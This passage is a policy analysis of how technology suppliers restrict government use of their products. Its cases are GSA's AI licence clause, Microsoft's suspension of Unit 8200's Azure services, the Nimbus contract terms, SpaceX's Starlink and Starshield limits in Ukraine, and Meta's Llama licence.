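Before either side had invested in the relationship, the March draft would have given the government the residual right to decide how to use a model. A developer could not have waited until an agency depended on its model and then reinterpreted its policy or demanded payment for an exception. This would have addressed the Pentagon's fear of having to call Anthropic in the middle of an operation.

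The draft let an agency and a supplier jointly revise the licence for a particular order, so a developer could have asked for its restriction back. If nothing hindered bargaining, they would restore any restriction that the developer valued more than the agency valued the use it prohibited. In practice, an official who agreed to restore one would have to explain why the agency had accepted less than the standard terms.

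Suppliers may charge more if they have to give up control over how their models are used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer sees a one-in-ten chance that an agency will use its model in a way that harms the developer by 100 units. The expected harm is 10 units. If the contract would earn a profit of 8 units, the developer will either decline it or raise the price by at least 2. The agency pays the higher price even if it never wanted to use the model that way. A standard clause can still be worthwhile if it reduces negotiation costs by more than the price increase.

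If the June licence wording survives, the final clause divides control differently. The agency decides about uses within the order, and the developer can refuse any others. An agency that discovers a new use halfway through therefore needs the developer's consent, like the publisher in Grossman and Hart's example who wants another print run. The agency can avoid this by ordering "assistance with all the agency's work", which would come close to permitting any lawful purpose. The protection a restriction gives thus depends on how broadly the agency writes its order and whether the supplier accepts it.

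The clause does less to protect suppliers from hold-up by the government. The June draft required suppliers to reserve any custom version for the government's exclusive use. A supplier could not sell that work elsewhere if the agency suspended the model, so the contract itself made the investment relationship-specific. The Coalition warned that this would discourage investment, as the theory also predicts.

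The final clause can also shift part of the government's switching cost to the supplier. If the government terminates an order for cause, the supplier may owe the costs of removing the model, up to 25 per cent of the order's value. On a $10 million order, the supplier could owe up to $2.5 million. If removal cost $4 million, the agency would then pay only $1.5 million, so it would have less reason to fear losing the supplier.

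There is little evidence yet that the clause has driven sellers away or raised prices. Companies warned in August that they might sell to agencies outside GSA. In October, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, said the final text still had areas that "could hamper technology companies from participating". These are predictions from parties with an interest in looser terms. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) reported on 23 October that a Maryland AI firm had agreed to offer agencies significant discounts until September 2028. The deal shows that at least one seller still wanted GSA's business, but Konkel does not say whether the new clause applies to it, and one discount cannot show what prices would have been without the clause.

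### Present status

GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, which departs from GSA's own regulation for a whole category of contracts. Contracting officers could use the clause as soon as GSA issued it, and it became mandatory for new contracts within its scope on 19 October. They may also add it to existing contracts. GSA was scheduled to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November.

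The clause applies when the government buys a language model, or a product with one as a material feature, and the model handles government data. It generally does not cover tools that a contractor uses only internally. It also would not have governed the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI developers, because those were "other transactions".

The deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation through formal rulemaking, which requires another round of public comment. GSA has given no dates for this, and *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) described the rulemaking as still to come as of 27 November. During the comment period, suppliers can again ask for a narrower override, and Palantir can renew its argument that GSA has no independent authority to make a government-wide rule.

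## Microsoft, Google and Amazon as cloud suppliers to Israel

GSA's clause overrides a supplier's terms only where the two conflict. Israel reportedly went much further in 2021, barring Google and Amazon from suspending its cloud services even if Israel broke their terms. Microsoft supplied the same government under its ordinary terms. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some services to an Israeli intelligence unit after journalists reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on the company's servers. All three companies run their clouds in their own data centres and are technically able to cut off a customer, so the contracts probably explain most of the difference.

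### What Microsoft forbade and what it could see

Israel's defense ministry bought Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, on standard commercial terms. Microsoft (2025) said in May 2025 that these terms require human oversight of AI and forbid uses that harm people or affect them in ways the law prohibits. That August it said its terms also forbid storing phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

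+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with The Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, traces the project to a late 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the US National Security Agency. Engineers from Microsoft and the unit then built a separate area of Azure for the unit. Its own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but with Azure it began to keep those of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, or about 200 million hours of audio, though the leaked documents don't show how much of this belonged to Unit 8200.

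Microsoft says that it did not know about the calls, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella attended the meeting for only ten minutes. An intelligence source told +972 that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio, and could easily have guessed the rest. Both accounts could be true if the subsidiary kept its suspicions from headquarters.

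Microsoft had already looked for misuse once. According to a story carried by Fortune, the Associated Press had reported that the Israeli military used Azure to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance. Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees, hired an outside firm and announced in May 2025 that it had found no breach of its terms. It cautioned that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds.

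Microsoft missed the calls, which were on its own machines, mainly because it does not open customers' files, and not because of either limit. A supplier that has promised its customers privacy sees how much storage they buy but not what they put there, so it can know little more about a forbidden use than a supplier whose product runs on an air-gapped network.

### What journalists and employees supplied

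On 6 August 2025, The Guardian and its partners published their findings, based on internal Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Nine days later, Microsoft opened a second review because the report contained "additional and precise allegations". In a memo to staff, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented the company from accessing (Smith, 2025).

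Microsoft employees had been protesting for months. Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud* reports that a group called No Azure for Apartheid disrupted company events and that Microsoft dismissed five employees in connection with the protests. In July, 60 investors with shares worth $80 million asked the company to review how it monitored customers who misuse AI.

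IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* argues that Microsoft acted because of outside journalism and the legal review that followed, not because of staff criticism or whistleblowing. The timing partly supports this, since an earlier review prompted by employees' complaints had found nothing. But the reporters relied on sources at Microsoft and leaked company documents, so insiders seem to have contributed to detection, even if the protests alone did not.

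This kind of detection is hard to plan for. Engineers were building the system by early 2022, and the public didn't learn about it until more than three years later. It also depended on eleven people talking to reporters about secret work, at some risk to themselves.

### What Microsoft checked and what it cut

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for the second review. The investigators read financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the ministry's files. They found evidence for parts of The Guardian's report, including records of the ministry's use of AI services and of how much Azure storage it used in the Netherlands. According to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance*, the news outlets had also reported that Microsoft's internal data linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200.

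Microsoft presumably had much of this information before August, but a large storage bill isn't evidence of surveillance unless someone explains what the customer is storing. The journalists' sources provided that explanation. The Decoder points out that nobody in the review examined the contents of the military's data, so Microsoft acted on circumstantial evidence.

Smith announced on 25 September that Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the ministry had a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. Microsoft continued to supply the ministry with software, professional services, and other cloud and AI services, including translation, and kept up its cybersecurity work for Israel. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the remaining services help with surveillance.

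Microsoft gave up some revenue by enforcing its terms. In 2023 it expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. But that is a small sum for Microsoft. The calls were stored in the Netherlands, where it might face action under European privacy law. It also had to consider its staff, its investors, and other customers who rely on its privacy promises. In terms of the credibility condition, the harm it could avoid by enforcing its terms probably exceeded the revenue it lost.

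### The Nimbus contract

Project Nimbus is Israel's programme for moving government data and software to commercial clouds. *Amazon's AWS and Google big winners* (Orbach, 2021) reports that in April 2021 the government chose Google and Amazon over Microsoft, Oracle and IBM for the $1.2 billion project, which covers the public sector and the military. *Nimbus Tender*, by Israel's Government Procurement Administration, lists the defense ministry and the armed forces among the bodies that work on the project.

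The Guardian, +972 and Local Call later obtained Israeli finance ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract. In an investigation republished by The Wire, they report that the contract prohibits Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service or the companies change their policies. A company that imposed such restrictions would face legal action and heavy financial penalties.

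| Question | Microsoft | Google and Amazon under Nimbus |
|---|---|---|
| Whose terms apply? | Microsoft's standard terms | Terms that the Israeli government adjusted and keeps secret |
| What is forbidden? | Mass surveillance of civilians, among other uses | Reportedly, breaking Israeli law, infringing copyright and reselling the technology |
| May the supplier suspend service? | Yes | Reportedly not, even for a breach of its own terms |
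| What would suspension cost the supplier? | Lost business | Lost business, a lawsuit and financial penalties |

Several other documents support this account. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes a 63-page overview from the government's contracting portal, which states that the adjusted terms "are the only terms that shall apply". Another document, on outside companies' software sold through Nimbus, rules out restrictions of any kind, including "permitted use" rules. In December 2020, a Google lawyer warned executives that the contract would be non-negotiable, that the government could change it unilaterally, and that Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages if Israel broke the rules on permitted uses.

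The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes an internal Google report, written before the company won the contract, that predicted "very limited visibility" into Israel's use of the service. A later internal report noted that Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years and that Google would have little ability to leave. Asked by reporters in 2021 whether Google could ever terminate the service, a finance ministry lawyer replied that under the tender "the answer is no".

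These documents come from both parties to the contract and broadly agree, so the reported ban on suspension is probably accurate. The main missing evidence is the adjusted terms, which the finance ministry calls confidential.

Google maintains that the ministries using Nimbus "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy", and that the contract is not directed at highly sensitive or classified work, or at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. The first claim could be literally true if "our Terms of Service" means the adjusted version. One of Google's internal reports suggests that the acceptable-use policy was mainly aimed at content such as sexual images and computer viruses, and rated the risk of Israel breaking it as relatively low. The policy may therefore apply to the ministries without forbidding anything they want to do.

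Amazon says it does not discuss customers without their consent and does not "have visibility into their workloads". Israel's finance ministry has said Google and Amazon have accepted "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests", but refuses to discuss the terms.

### Secrecy and foreign courts

Nimbus also makes a forbidden use harder to detect. Google agreed to set up a team of Israeli employees with security clearances who would receive government information they could not share with the company. The employees most likely to learn of a misuse might therefore be unable to report it to anyone who could act on it.

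Israel also worried that foreign courts could secretly obtain its data. Under the leaked terms, if a foreign court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids them to tell Israel, they must send Israel a coded payment within 24 hours. The amount in shekels is based on the country's dialling code, so an American order would require 1,000 and an Italian one 3,900. If identifying the country would reveal too much, the company pays 100,000. Google and Amazon deny evading their legal obligations, and Israel's finance ministry says it is baseless to suggest that Israel compels companies to break the law. Neither company would say whether it had ever used the code.

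### Why the companies accepted

Google expected to earn $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027 from an Israeli data centre that would serve private companies as well as the government. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google hired to vet the deal, recommended withholding machine learning and AI tools from the Israeli military. The Intercept reported in 2022 that Google had made its full set of AI tools available to government customers, including the defense ministry.

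Microsoft lost its bid for Nimbus partly because it refused some of Israel's terms, according to The Guardian's reporting, summarised in Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*. Israel set its conditions while five large companies were competing, so a supplier that refused could lose the whole contract to a rival. According to a government memo written after the signing, the winners had agreed to "subordinate" their own terms of service to the contract.

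### Deterrence in the two contracts

The deterrence condition (p × L ≥ v) was hard to meet for Unit 8200 because v, the value of the forbidden use, was probably high. Several of +972's sources said the stored calls had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks, though an officer described searching them for an excuse to arrest someone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that storing the calls is worth 40 to the unit and that it would lose 15 by moving them to another cloud. If the chance of detection was 0.1 before August 2025, the unit's expected loss was 1.5. The journalists in effect raised that chance to 1 and the expected loss to 15, which is still less than 40.

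Microsoft could have imposed a larger loss by freezing the files on the day The Guardian published its report, because the unit might then have lost recordings it could never collect again. But Microsoft's only evidence was a news report, and other customers would have worried about losing their own data because of an accusation in the press.

Microsoft could also have threatened to withdraw products that are harder to replace than storage. Globes' *Israeli ministries slow to adopt AWS, Google cloud services* found that most ministries were still working with Microsoft 30 months after Google and Amazon won Nimbus. The defense ministry kept its Windows and Office licences even though the finance ministry pressed it to switch to Google's office software. Withdrawing those licences would have hurt the defense ministry much more, but it would also have cost Microsoft more revenue and disrupted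 many people who had nothing to do with the phone calls.

Under Nimbus, L is close to zero as long as Google and Amazon honour the reported terms, so even perfect detection would not deter a forbidden use. Either company could break the contract and suspend service, but the penalties for doing so would count as retaliation in the credibility condition.

Legal liability might give Google a reason to suspend the service. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer who reviewed parts of Google's report, told The Intercept that a claimant might have a case if Google knew, or should have known, that its software was being used in serious abuses. But there is almost no precedent for holding a software company responsible for what an army does with its product. If courts did so, Google could face damages abroad for continuing the service and penalties in Israel for suspending it.

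### Whether the surveillance ended

Unit 8200 seems to have moved the calls before Microsoft cut it off. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of The Guardian's report, says that an archive of up to 8,000 terabytes left the Netherlands within days of the August article. Smith announced the suspension seven weeks later. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the archive to Amazon's cloud.

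Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented on the plan, and there is no public confirmation that the archive reached Amazon. The military had earlier denied that Microsoft stored or processed data for it, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's findings. The unit apparently kept the recordings and had another supplier available, so the surveillance probably continued elsewhere. If the recordings did go to Amazon under Nimbus, they would be covered by Amazon's reported promise never to suspend the service.

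The move may also have made the archive harder for foreign courts to reach. In 2022 Israel's justice ministry warned that human rights laws in France and Germany could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. Google and Amazon had agreed to build data centres in Israel, which would help keep government data away from foreign regulators.

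Microsoft ended its part in storing the calls, and the unit lost access to a system that engineers had designed specially for it. It is unclear how much this hurt the unit. One source told +972 that buying servers would have been much cheaper than using Azure, but others said the archive was too large for military servers alone.

Lawfare argues that governments' growing reliance on technology companies lets those companies regulate surveillance in practice, because they can use "kill switches". Microsoft's action only partly supports this, because a company can refuse to host a surveillance programme but can't end it if the government can buy storage from a competitor that has agreed not to interfere.

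### Developments in 2026

Microsoft later investigated other Israeli military units. In May 2026 it announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli subsidiary, was leaving. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that he left after an investigation into whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the defense ministry's use of Azure. Several managers responsible for governance also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the subsidiary. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* attributes Haimovich's departure directly to the review.

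Microsoft announced only that Haimovich was "stepping down" and praised the subsidiary's growth. No Azure for Apartheid accused the company of trying to hide what it had done (The National, 2026).

Microsoft may have lost more business by enforcing its terms than the subscriptions it disabled. According to estimates in Globes, the defense ministry's computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, which left Microsoft mostly with simpler products such as office software. Amazon and Google reportedly could not enforce a restriction as Microsoft had. Microsoft's contract with the ministry was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale.

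On 7 May EFF, a digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and three other organisations in asking Microsoft to publish its findings. The National reported in early June that Microsoft had finished its inquiry. The final summary confirmed the September findings but added little detail about them and did not mention the departures in Israel.

In the summary, Microsoft promised several changes, though none would let it read customers' files. It will improve its checks before signing national security contracts and periodically review how its policies apply as a project changes. Employees can report suspected misuse anonymously through a new channel, so Microsoft might hear the next warning before a newspaper does. The company is also reviewing how it oversees security clearances outside the United States, since employees who hold them may be unsure what they can tell headquarters.

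EFF also wrote to Google and Amazon about their human rights commitments and says neither gave a substantive answer. It has since called on both to publish an independent assessment of Nimbus without waiting for an incident like Microsoft's. An assessment could help the public better understand the risks, but it would not give either company the right to suspend service.

Campaigners have also turned to regulators. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained about Microsoft to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Zazoom's *Microsoft agevola la sorveglianza di Israele sui palestinesi* (2026) reported on 7 December that two organisations had asked the Dutch privacy authority to investigate the company over surveillance in the West Bank. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) records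 that a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second warning that day about the services it still supplies. A regulator could demand evidence Microsoft chose not to examine, but Unit 8200 had reportedly moved the calls out of the Netherlands sixteen months earlier.

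## Starlink in Ukraine: a supplier that could switch the service off

Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, since Russia's 2022 invasion. Unit 8200 had apparently moved its recordings off Microsoft's servers before Microsoft cut the unit off, but Ukraine's army had no comparable service to switch to. A year into the war, Fortune (2023) reported that Ukraine had "no viable alternative" for the links that served its drones and artillery.

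Starlink is not an AI product, but SpaceX had some view of how the customer used it and a way to stop that use, both of which Anthropic lacked at the Pentagon. A Starlink terminal works only while connected to SpaceX's satellites, so SpaceX can tell where a terminal is and how fast it is moving, and can disconnect it at any time.

### Limits on place and purpose

SpaceX divides its coverage map into hexagonal cells and can turn service on or off in each one. In 2022 it provided no coverage near Crimea, which Russia has occupied since 2014. Roulette (2023) reports in *SpaceX curbed Ukraine's use of Starlink internet for drones* that by February 2023 the company had also taken steps to stop Ukraine's army from using Starlink to control drones.

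Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, accepted that soldiers used Starlink to communicate but said the company had never meant it for offensive purposes. According to Kyiv Post, she said the contract was for humanitarian uses, such as connecting hospitals. She would not explain how SpaceX limited the drones' use of Starlink.

Starlink's written terms were vague. According to an Ars Technica article reposted by the blog Mesazona (2023), they described Starlink as "not designed or intended for use with or in offensive or defensive weaponry". This reads more like a disclaimer than a ban. A supplier that had to enforce it in court would want clearer wording, but SpaceX could limit the connection without going to court.

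### Crimea

In September 2022 Ukraine tried to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea with naval drones that relied on Starlink. The drones lost their connection and washed ashore. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had "secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage" near the coast that night. Snopes (2023) recounts that CNN and the Washington Post repeated the story and later corrected it.

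According to the Post's correction, reproduced by The Daily Wire, Musk had disabled coverage within 100 km of the coast before the attack began, then refused a Ukrainian request to turn it on. Isaacson said he had mistaken a restatement of existing policy for a new decision, KTVZ reported. Musk gave a slightly different account in a post quoted in TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*, writing that the regions had never been active and that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything".

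The corrections rely heavily on Musk's own account, but nobody disputes that he refused. ABC17 News quotes him explaining that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation".

According to Isaacson, the Ukrainians thought coverage reached Crimea. An undisclosed limit can ruin an operation even if nobody switches the service off during it, because an army can only plan around limits it knows about. The Ukrainians then had to ask a company for permission in the middle of an attack. The Pentagon later said it feared being put in the same position by Anthropic.

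### The reported shutdown near Kherson

A more serious allegation concerns the Kherson region, where Ukraine was trying to recapture territory in the same month. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage there. The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* says that Reuters had three sources and that the order covered an area near Beryslav where Ukrainian troops were trying to encircle Russian forces.

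Online.ua's *Did Musk order to turn off Starlink during the AFU counteroffensive* reports that SpaceX staff disconnected at least a hundred terminals, whose cells went blank on the company's internal map. Some drones stopped working, and artillery units that used Starlink had trouble finding targets. Daily Asian Age (2025), which carried the Reuters report, describes panicked Ukrainian calls to the Pentagon, where officials could explain very little.

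SpaceX has called the report inaccurate, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*. The report's anonymous sources were describing events nearly three years old, but they gave specific details, including what one engineer told colleagues after receiving the order. If the report is accurate, it is much stronger evidence than the Crimea episode of what a supplier can do, because it would mean SpaceX cut off a service that troops were using in battle.

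### Why the restrictions held

SpaceX could block a use directly, as OpenAI's filters can, and Ukraine had no second network that would carry the same traffic.

SpaceX also risked little by enforcing its restrictions. Musk said in October 2022 that Starlink in Ukraine cost $20 million a month and that SpaceX could not fund it indefinitely, according to The National (2023). By that account, SpaceX had little revenue to lose (r), and Ukraine could hardly retaliate against a company its army relied on (G). SpaceX therefore avoided the problem in the earlier worked example, where the developer lost leverage as its revenue from a dependent customer grew.

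In September 2022, SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could not go on funding the service, as *Pentagon confirms it's buying SpaceX Starlink services for Ukraine* reports. This was the closest SpaceX came to what economists call hold-up, but it was asking to stop donating, not breaking a bargain, and Musk asked for nothing in return over Crimea.

These distinctions may not matter much to a government. In each case, an army had come to depend on a private supplier that could then decide what the army was able to do. This is better evidence for the Pentagon's fear than anything Anthropic is known to have done. In 2023, Jack Reed, a senior Democratic senator, objected to Musk or anyone else outside government having "the last word" on national security (Fortune, 2023). Other senators on his committee pressed the Pentagon to explain why Musk, and not an official, was deciding where Ukraine could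 use the network.

### What the Pentagon bought

On 1 June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was paying SpaceX for Starlink services in Ukraine. It withheld the contract's cost, timing and length for security reasons (Defense News, 2023). Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Wins Pentagon Deal for Starlink in Ukraine* (2023) reports that the purchase also covered terminals for Ukraine's military and that the money probably came from a fund for Ukraine's long-term security.

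The contract gave SpaceX revenue that it could lose by restricting the service, and a customer with far more ways to retaliate than Ukraine had. Because the terms are secret, it is unclear whether they prevented SpaceX from limiting coverage.

The US government has more control over Starshield, a military-grade service that SpaceX developed for governments and runs over the Starlink network. The Pentagon is its biggest customer and has also bought dedicated satellites, including some for missile warning. AFP's *Musk suggests US govt behind any slowdown in Ukraine's Starshield system* (2026) quotes Musk as saying that Starshield systems are "owned and controlled by the US government", and that the military and ultimately the president decide any limits on speed or use. If he is right, the government has bought the residual right to decide how customers may use the service.

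SpaceX's objection to drones did not last. By October 2026 Starshield was the "backbone" of Ukraine's drone operations, according to CBS News' *Ukraine says it regained full use of Starlink*. SpaceX may have accepted payment to allow this, given in to pressure or changed its mind.

### Blocking Russian terminals

SpaceX also used its controls against unauthorized users. TechSpot reports that Russian forces had obtained thousands of terminals on the black market in Central Asia. In late 2025 a Russian unit used Starlink to guide drones against moving vehicles on Ukraine's main supply route in western Donbas, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026).

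In early 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government introduced a whitelist and a speed limit, which made terminals much less useful on drones. SpaceX began deactivating terminals in Ukraine that their owners had not registered through either DELTA, a military platform, or Diia, the government's app for public services (Kolomychenko, 2026). Even registered terminals were to work only when stationary or moving slowly, according to *Starlink registration*. The speed limit did not apply to Ukraine's military terminals because they had access to Starshield.

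| Control | How it works | Whom it can affect by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Area | SpaceX turns off a cell on its map | Everyone in the cell, including friendly troops |
| Account | Only terminals on a list can connect | Legitimate users who have not registered |
| Speed | A terminal that moves too fast loses its connection | Vehicles and defensive drones |

On 1 February Musk said that the steps against Russian use seemed to have worked. A source in Ukraine's general staff said that Russian attacks had declined in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026), though Ukraine had an interest in reporting a decline. Drones can also get around the block by using mobile networks, with 4G modems and stolen SIM cards, according to Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* Kolomychenko argues that Russia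 can find replacements for Starlink.

The measures were precise enough to disconnect one army and leave another on the same front online. But SpaceX had been able to disconnect terminals since the start of the war, and Russian units had used them anyway. SpaceX could not tell from a terminal's location alone which side was using it, so it needed Ukraine's list. An AI developer that can block any request has a similar problem when it doesn't know who is making the request or why.

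### The speed limits of autumn 2026

Starshield's exemption from the speed limit failed in October. On the morning of the 14th, Ukraine's military command reported that drones were losing their connections above 160 km/h. The next day the threshold fell to 60–80 km/h, and a day later it rose again, according to Meduza. The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* reports that troops had to cancel combat missions. On 24 October Ukraine's defence minister said that full service had returned, with stable connections above 400 km/h.

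*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report, attributes this claim to two US officials and one Western official. At the time, Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. A senior US official replied that "no such request was ever made by the president", which leaves open whether someone else in the White House made it. Trump said that he hadn't given the order and didn't think Musk had, according to *'It wasn’t me, and I don’t think it was Elon'* (Arhirova, 2026). *Elon Musk Ordered Starshield Slowdown That Ukraine Says Hampered Defense* (Prior, 2026) reports that Musk did give the order, which contradicts Musk's own account.

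The Reuters account seems the most likely, since Ukrainian officials said Washington had given them the same explanation. If it is right, this was closer to textbook hold-up than anything in 2022, because the US government would have been using Ukraine's dependence on the service to extract an unrelated concession. The Pentagon had protected itself against Musk by buying control of Starshield, but Ukraine remained just as exposed, because it now depended on the US government's decisions as well as SpaceX's technology.

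The limits returned in November. President Zelensky said on the 12th that they applied above 161 km/h, along the front and over occupied territory. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Says 100% of Missions Are Failing Under Starshield Restrictions*, Ukraine claimed every mission was failing, while SpaceX denied making any changes. Vivdych (2026) writes in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* that the cap keeps interceptors from catching jet-powered Russian drones. In that article, Kyiv says SpaceX blamed a technical problem, and Musk says he restricted only Starlink.

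Officials have also given conflicting accounts of the contract. The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026) quotes Denys Sienik, Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington, as saying the contract runs until mid-2027. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said on 2 December that Starshield was not yet operating in Ukraine because the contracts were not final, according to Militarnyi's *Rubio* (2026). Rubio may have meant a new agreement, but that would not explain how Ukrainian drones were using Starshield in October. Sienik said Ukraine had asked the Pentagon, the White House and SpaceX about the October limits, and "nobody provided answers". When a company and a government share control of a service, the user may be unable to find out which of them restricted it.

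### The search for substitutes

SpaceX's restrictions held because Ukraine depended on Starlink, but each reported use of them gave Ukraine and its allies more reason to end that dependence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cut-off during an offensive would cause Ukraine losses worth 200. If Ukraine puts the chance of a cut-off at 2 per cent a year, a complete backup is worth 4 a year. If an actual cut-off raises that estimate to 20 per cent, the backup is worth 40 a year. At a price of 25 a year, Ukraine would buy the backup only after the cut-off. Even then, it wouldn't pay that price for a backup that prevented half the loss, which would be worth 20 a year.

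RBC-Ukraine repeats Reuters' finding that the Kherson order "dented Kyiv's trust in Starlink". The first satellite of a planned Ukrainian network reached orbit on 1 October 2026, two weeks before the Starshield limits. *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk* (Averre, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian company HIMERA and the Danish company GomSpace announced a successful test on 27 October. It also reports that the network may never match Starlink's scale. The European Union had ordered a much larger network, IRIS², in December 2024, with about 290 satellites and full service planned for around 2030.

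Some of these substitutes still rely on SpaceX to reach orbit. The Ukrainian satellite flew on a SpaceX rocket, and SatNews' *Ukraine Reports Renewed Starshield Velocity Restrictions on Military Drones* (2026) lists a SpaceX launch on 30 November for 32 satellites of Eutelsat's OneWeb, Starlink's main European competitor. Amazon is building a rival network and can launch it on other companies' rockets. But Amazon is also American, so if the October order came from the White House, having Amazon as a second supplier might not protect Ukraine from another such order.

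The Pentagon needed only about six months to replace Claude in most of its classified work, because rival models could take over. By contrast, four years after Musk refused the request over Crimea, Ukraine had only one satellite of its own in orbit. An AI developer that restricts how a government uses its models can therefore expect to lose its leverage much sooner than SpaceX would, unless those models are far better than its competitors'.

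## Meta's Llama licence, and technical limits on models already handed over

SpaceX could limit Ukraine's drones because every terminal had to connect to its satellites, but a downloaded AI model needs no connection to its developer. Meta released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, under a licence that forbade military use. Researchers linked to China's army still built a military tool on one of them, and Meta could do little except object.

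### A legal claim and nothing else

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits using the model, or letting others use it, for activities that risk death or injury. Its first examples are "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Read broadly, the policy rules out almost any work for an army, which is much more than Anthropic's two bans cover.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) makes such a policy binding by incorporating it by reference. A user accepts the agreement by clicking a button or simply by using the model. If the user breaks any term, Meta may terminate the licence, and the user must then delete the model. California's courts have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes.

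In June 2024 six researchers from three Chinese institutions described how they had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. Pomfret and Pang (2024) report in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that the researchers intended their tool, ChatBIT, to process intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta told Pomfret and Pang that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy".

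Meta had no good way to act on that objection. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that the company cannot see what users put into a downloaded model or what comes out. In this case, reporters read the researchers' own paper, which named Llama. Meta could have terminated the licence, but it could not have checked whether anyone deleted the file. A California court could have ruled in Meta's favour, but it had no power over the Chinese army. Damages would also have been hard to calculate, because Llama was free and Meta had lost no fee.

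The breach may not have mattered much militarily. The researchers used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the paper didn't say whether anyone had put it into service. In another case, two researchers at a state-owned Chinese aircraft maker had written about using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare.

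The same ban probably had more effect on American companies that supply the US military than on China's army, which it may have done almost nothing to stop. A defense contractor has property that a California court can reach, lawyers who read licences, and customers who would dislike a public dispute with Meta.

### Permission for the US and its allies

In November 2024, the month Reuters published its report, Meta opened Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, argues that American open models should become the world's standard before Chinese ones do, and doesn't mention ChatBIT. Some of the uses he describes are mundane, such as summarising aircraft maintenance documents. But Scale AI, a company that adapts models for customers, was already training Llama to help plan operations and find adversaries' vulnerabilities.

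Meta soon extended the permission to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union (Kaplan, 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*). Meta said it would consider more countries in consultation with the US government, which gives Washington some say over who may use Llama for defense under Meta's licence.

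Neither announcement lists any military use that remains prohibited. Both say that governments have a responsibility to use AI ethically and in line with international law, which leaves the judgement to the governments. Other government agencies can email Meta to request uses that the policy forbids, and Meta considers these requests case by case.

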